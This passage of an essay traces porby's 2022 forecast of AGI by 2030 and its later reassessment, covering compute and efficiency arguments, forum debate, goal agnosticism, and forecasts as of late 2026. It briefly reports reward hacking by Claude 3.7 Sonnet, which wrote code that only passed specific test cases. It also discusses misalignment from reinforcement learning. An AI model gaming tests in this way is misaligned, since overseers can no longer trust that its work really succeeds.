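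To show why such a number should worry people, porby imagined a version of Chinchilla with a thousand times as many parameters, trained on a thousand times as much text, ignoring where the text would come from. Training it would take a million times the computation, which a million GPT3s could finish in about six weeks. He expected better designs than today's transformers by then, and he was not at all confident that even this crudely scaled-up model would stay "weak and safe".

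He was equally sure, at over 90%, that the hardware of 2022 was already sufficient for AGI, given the right software. If so, new software could bring about AGI "in one round of research papers". This claim is important to his case because it means that a slump in chipmaking would not necessarily delay AGI.

The claim that 2022 hardware is enough for AGI is very hard to test. Failure to build AGI on that hardware can't refute it, because the right software may still be undiscovered, but success could confirm it. porby said that a large company could have used 1,000 GPT3s in 2022, and a million A100s running at full speed for a year perform about 5 × 10^27 operations. If a developer trains an AGI with fewer operations than that, and it runs acceptably on A100s, he was right. An AGI that needed more would leave the matter open, since somebody might later find a way to train it with less computation.

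### How close chips are to the physical limit

porby based his other 2043 forecast, the 100-fold gain in energy efficiency (70%), on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 65 °C, or 338.15 kelvin, this is about 3.2 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 drawing 350 watts does 378 trillion 32-bit operations a second. porby guessed that each operation erases 128 bits, so the minimum for a second's work is

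128 × 378 × 10^12 × 3.2 × 10^-21 J ≈ 0.156 millijoules.

The chip actually uses 350 joules, which is 2.24 million times as much. (One reader saw the temperature given in Celsius and said the slip significantly undermined their confidence in the rest of the essay. porby had converted it to kelvin for the calculation, and the answer was right.)

A factor of 2.24 million is 21 doublings. Koomey's law is the observation that the energy efficiency of computing grows exponentially. With a doubling time of 2.6 years, the trend would reach the limit in about 55 years. No real chip will get that close. porby assumed that a whole chip might come within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. That leaves 11 doublings, which would take 29 years and end in about 2051, the middle of his 2040 to 2060 range for stagnation. A 100-fold gain by 2043 needs fewer than seven doublings in 21 years, so the forecast allows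 for some slowing.

In a comment on the essay, Jacob Cannell called this part naive. He wrote that most of the energy a modern chip uses goes into moving bits around rather than into logic operations. A chip has to charge and discharge its wires to send a signal, which takes more energy over longer distances, and porby's calculation leaves this out. Cannell thought chips already used only a few times the practical minimum energy, and that the industry had good reasons to think the end of Moore's law was approaching.

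The dispute is over how far above Landauer's limit a working chip has to stay. porby put it at 1,000 times because he knew of no strong reason to think otherwise. His best support was the history of computing efficiency. ENIAC, the 1940s computer, drew about 150 kilowatts to do some 400 operations a second, and the H100 is about fourteen orders of magnitude more efficient. If Cannell's "few times" means five, his figure is about 450,000 times, and at Koomey's pace efficiency gains run out around 2028. Cannell had a mechanism to support his estimate, while the long record of progress is weak evidence of where progress will stop. porby conceded that he had left a lot out but didn't think it changed his conclusion. He was right about that for a median AGI date of 2030, since chipmakers can keep adding computing power for years by making more chips. The limits matter more to someone who expects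 AGI in the 2040s or later.

The two then appeared to agree that a 100-fold gain in efficiency was likely, but Cannell meant training performance per dollar, while porby meant energy efficiency. Physics sets no minimum price for a computation, as porby pointed out, so chips can keep getting cheaper after their energy efficiency stops improving.

The two measures are still linked, because electricity is part of the cost of computing. If a $25,000 chip draws 350 watts for five years in a data centre that uses twice as much power as its chips, electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $2,450, or 9% of the combined cost of the chip and its electricity. Even if the chip were free, the same work would cost an eleventh as much. Leaving better software aside, a 100-fold gain per dollar therefore also needs at least a ninefold gain in energy efficiency. That is somewhat more than Cannell's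 few times, and far less than the 100 times porby forecast.

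## How the author and readers reassessed the post

On 13 October 2022, two weeks after porby published his essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, curated it, which meant that it carried an editor's recommendation and went out to the site's email subscribers. A week later, a user called Sen saved a copy to the Internet Archive and asked people to judge it in 5 to 15 years. Sen expected the forecast to fail and wanted "no rationalising past this".

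porby replied that he hoped the forces of the cosmos would make him look silly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, took up the question of whom to trust. People whose past predictions came true deserve the most trust, he wrote, but he wasn't sure that people who never predict anything deserve more of it than people who got something wrong. Sen was harsher. Someone who warns of disaster can always say afterwards that warning was safer than silence, which Sen called "ethical posturing", and forecasters who turn out wrong should answer for whatever their forecasts cost society.

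porby asked whether society would then pay him if he was right. He was willing to lose reputation over a bad forecast, or money over a lost bet. But he thought Sen's reasoning, taken to its limit, "yields arresting seismologists". Sen answered that respect was the payment for being right, and that keeping a record was a long way from putting anyone on trial.

Sen's record is useful, but the first date for checking it, October 2027, is too early because it falls before porby's median. Even the outcome at the end of 2030 can't settle a 50% forecast. People can still compare that forecast with a rival one. The trapezoid that Beckstead described for the Future Fund starts at about 1% a year and declines slowly, which puts roughly 8% on AGI by the end of 2030. If AGI arrives by then, the result favours porby over Beckstead by 50 to 8, or about six to one. If it doesn't, the result favours Beckstead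 by 92 to 50, which is less than two to one.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reader asked whether it was time to declare porby right. Sen defended porby's definition of AGI. porby had given an 80% chance of catastrophe if AGI came by 2025, and a less than 5% chance of it coming that early. Since humanity was still here, Sen argued, either GPT-4 was not AGI in porby's sense or porby had been badly wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because an 80% chance of catastrophe leaves room for survival, and a catastrophe might take longer than a few weeks. But porby agreed with the conclusion. He said that GPT-4 was about what he had expected, that he had not noticeably changed his timelines, and that he would be pretty surprised "if GPT-5 eats us". GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and caused no such catastrophe.

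### The revised edition and the self-review

porby finished a new edition of *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* on 29 May 2023, two days before the deadline of Open Philanthropy's contest. He cut the material on risk and kept to timelines, improved some of the arguments and added a large new section, which he then redacted in the public version. He had held back details in 2022 as well, when he wrote about AI that does "actual reasoning". Readers can't weigh an argument they can't see, so the public case for 2030 is still mostly the one from 2022.

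The new edition did not win a prize. Schukraft lists six winners, who shared $225,000. One of the two first prizes went to an essay by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow that used markets to argue nearly the opposite of porby's case. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich soon, or to kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates adjusted for inflation would be high. The rates were not high, so the essay concluded that investors did not expect either outcome within 30 years. porby had read the chip market as a sign that AGI might be near. Both arguments use what people do with their money to estimate when AGI will arrive, but chip buyers are a small group close to the technology, while bond prices reflect the views of investors who may never have thought about AGI.

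We can infer little about the quality of porby's essay from its loss to such entries. One of the organizers explained in a comment that the judges wanted the best challenges to the funder's views, and so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the funder.

On 16 December 2023 porby reviewed his essay for LessWrong. He kept his timelines and revisited the Nvidia forecast, but his view of risk had changed considerably. His P(doom), the probability he gave to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, had fallen to about 30%. He now put the risk from technical failure, where an AI pursues aims nobody gave it, at about 5%. That was a cut of 75 to 90%, which implies an earlier figure between 20% and 50%. Most of the remaining risk was misuse, which he elsewhere put at around 80% of his total, or about 24 percentage points.

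Porby's research on language models changed his view. In 2022 he had pictured a powerful AI as an unbounded optimizer, a system that pushes the world towards some outcome by any means it can find. By late 2023 he thought token predictors could become extremely capable without being unbounded optimizers.

His reason is how developers train them. A token predictor learns from text that somebody has already written, so its predictions can't change the text that follows and it gains nothing by steering. The feedback is also very dense, because training scores every prediction. A passage of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 scores, and since GPT-3 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, each score can carry up to log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits of information. A model has very little freedom to learn something other than prediction and still score well on all of them. porby described the result as "a strong optimizer,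 just for something that doesn't route through the world".

porby called this property goal agnosticism. A developer can still ask such a model to imitate someone with goals, or build a system around it that pursues goals. He expected people to do so and didn't think they should avoid it. He saw the advantage as starting from a predictable component that people can direct.

People can still direct a goal-agnostic system badly. In his *FAQ what the heck is goal agnosticism*, porby called misuse an "extreme concern" and wrote that people should treat the abilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons. He worried about a world in which "TurboDemon.AI v8.5 is accessible to every local death cult". He thought this risk would be much harder to handle than nuclear or biological weapons, but not impossible, because there would be many messy chances to act along the way.

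The FAQ counts accidents as misuse, which makes the new figures harder to interpret. If a company gave a goal-agnostic model a carelessly worded objective and lost control of the result, many researchers would call that a failure of alignment, but porby could call it misuse. A commenter on the FAQ raised a related danger, that the goal-agnostic system could itself lose control by accident. So part of the 75 to 90% fall may reflect a change in what porby counts as technical failure, though the total of 30% doesn't depend on that classification.

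### What reinforcement learning does to the revision

In October 2022 porby wrote that if reinforcement learning became as successful as language models, his timelines would shorten and he would become more pessimistic about alignment. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on a large scale to produce reasoning models, rewarding the chains of thought that worked.

This kind of training lacks both of the features that reassured him. The model writes its own chain of thought, so each token affects what comes next, and training rewards steering towards a good result. The score may also come only at the end. If a model writes 1,000 tokens on a mathematics problem and is scored only on whether the answer is right, the whole attempt provides at most one bit of information, and many different ways of working would earn the same reward.

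porby knew where this could lead. In late 2023 he was replying to an argument that an AI which is good at long tasks must behave as though it wants something, and that what it wants will probably differ from what its programmers intended. He agreed for a large class of systems. Extreme optimization for a sparse or distant reward, he wrote, seemed to "effectively guarantee this outcome".

It is still debatable how extreme the training of reasoning models is. They start out as token predictors and keep most of what they learned that way, and rewarding a model for solving equations doesn't obviously teach it to take over anything. But training has taught models things that nobody wanted. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, sometimes wrote code that handled only the specific cases in a test instead of solving the problem. Anthropic traced this to reward hacking during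 reinforcement learning, which means earning the reward in a way the developers didn't intend. This behavior is far from unbounded optimization, but it is a small example of the mismatch that porby had agreed to expect.

In 2023, a reader warned porby that his safer path was "not robust to human temptation". The reader argued that if turning a goal-agnostic model into one with goals is easy and brings power or wealth, somebody will do it, and a careful majority won't help once one group has defected. porby answered that this would worry him more if staying on the path required a sacrifice. Under his model of progress, no inherently much more dangerous design would also be notably more rewarding.

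That answer has held up poorly. A commenter on *o1 is a bad idea* ranked four ways of building on a pretrained model, from light tuning with plenty of surrounding software to systems that reason in internal signals nobody can read. The commenter expected each step to make models more capable and less safe, and expected companies to take the steps anyway. The leading companies have all taken the first step, by training models on long chains of thought. The gain that persuaded them may have been moderate, since Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* judges that reinforcement learning and reasoning models probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the trend, but not massively faster.

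Under the condition porby set in October 2022, his 5% estimate for technical failure should have gone up. He could reply that reinforcement learning has so far worked as an addition to token prediction and hasn't matched token prediction's success on its own. His latest known self-assessment is from December 2023, nine months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so how he would apply the condition today is unknown.

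The effect on timelines is weaker. porby had half expected AI built for reasoning by 2024, so his 2030 median presumably allowed for it, and its arrival shouldn't move the date much. Wiblin (2026) describes larger swings among other people: short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, but forecasts in the second half of the year were longer than before those models appeared. One argument for the longer dates was that most of the gain came from letting models think for longer, so further gains would need more computation every time somebody used them.

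### The LessWrong vote

porby wrote his self-review for the LessWrong Review, in which users look back at posts more than a year after publication. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* gives the numbers for that round. Of 5,330 posts from 2022, 579 received preliminary votes, and the 363 with at least two votes went on to the review phase. Users then reviewed 168 of them, and only those could enter the final vote, which began in January 2024.

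The essay's only listed review appears to be porby's own. If so, he got the essay into the final vote himself, which the rules allowed. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* lists his review among the first four to win $200, the top prize. The organizers particularly wanted reviews that gave readers new information, and porby's did so by reporting which of his forecasts had failed and which beliefs he had dropped. The $200 is the only prize money he is known to have received for the essay.

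In the final vote, users could vote against a post or mark it as good (1 point), important (4 points) or extremely important (9 points). porby's essay came 53rd (number 52 in a list that starts at 0), three places short of the top 50 that the site celebrates. Another essay on the timing of AGI, *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, came 152nd. *chinchilla's wild implications*, about the shortage of training data, came 24th.

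The vote measures how much LessWrong's active users valued a post after more than a year. Those users had become very interested in AI by then, and one of them complained during the review that the topic was crowding out everything else. A high ranking shows that they found the reasoning worth keeping, but it can't show that the date is right. The voters didn't know what would happen by 2030 any more than porby did, and a reader who thought 2030 was far too early could still vote for a clear statement of the case. The top-ranked post, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, argues that AGI will very probably kill everyone, and porby disagreed with much of that by the time people voted.

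### Where the 2030 date stands in December 2026

AGI in porby's sense has not clearly arrived, and his median date is still four years away. That date was early by 2022 standards. Several prominent forecasts now fall near or before it, although they are forecasts of different things.

Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, an estimate he called provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). By minimal AGI he means roughly an AI that can do the thinking tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), but his definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work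 out general relativity.

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, forecasts two milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as one at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In that update, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland made their medians for the first milestone about a year and a half earlier, and moved their medians for the second by a similar amount. Lifland's median for the second had been the start of 2035, so his new one was around the middle of 2033.

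| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| porby, September 2022 | AI that could threaten humanity if misused or misaligned | median about 2030 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder | median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated Coder | median mid-2030 |
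| Lifland, early 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | median about mid-2033 |

The group's next update, in mid-2026, shortened these timelines slightly and added a simple way to estimate the first milestone. Kokotajlo guesses that AI makes software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the milestone in spring 2028. If engineers are now only 1.04 times as fast, which he treats as something like a lower bound, the gain needs nearly nine doublings, putting the milestone in 2030.

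The starting speed therefore matters less than it might seem, if the five-month figure is right. That figure rests partly on two surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up, first at 1.25 times and then, about seven months later, at 4 times. The AI Futures Project thinks the staff probably overestimate their speed-up. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates would be later if a government slowed it down.

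These forecasters draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than their number suggests. The fact that AGI has not yet arrived also counts slightly against porby's forecast. Suppose he had put 15% on AGI arriving by the end of 2026. If those years are ruled out, his new median is the date at which his original curve reached 15 + 85 ÷ 2 = 57.5%, somewhat later than 2030. Fast progress since 2022 supports an earlier date, though Lifland takes that progress seriously and still expects AI to match the top experts only after 2030.

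None of the other definitions covers porby's concern, which is whether an AI could threaten humanity's future. Developers' tests for help with biological weapons come closer, and they bear directly on misuse, which now makes up most of his P(doom). Anthropic uses two thresholds, a lower one for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

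Help with a known weapon could kill a great many people without threatening humanity's survival, so the lower threshold falls short of porby's definition. The higher one comes closer, though an AI could also become a threat in ways unrelated to biology. People also can't always put a model's knowledge to use. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a core set of tasks in a real laboratory and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed them. The models in that trial were more than a year older than Mythos 5.2.
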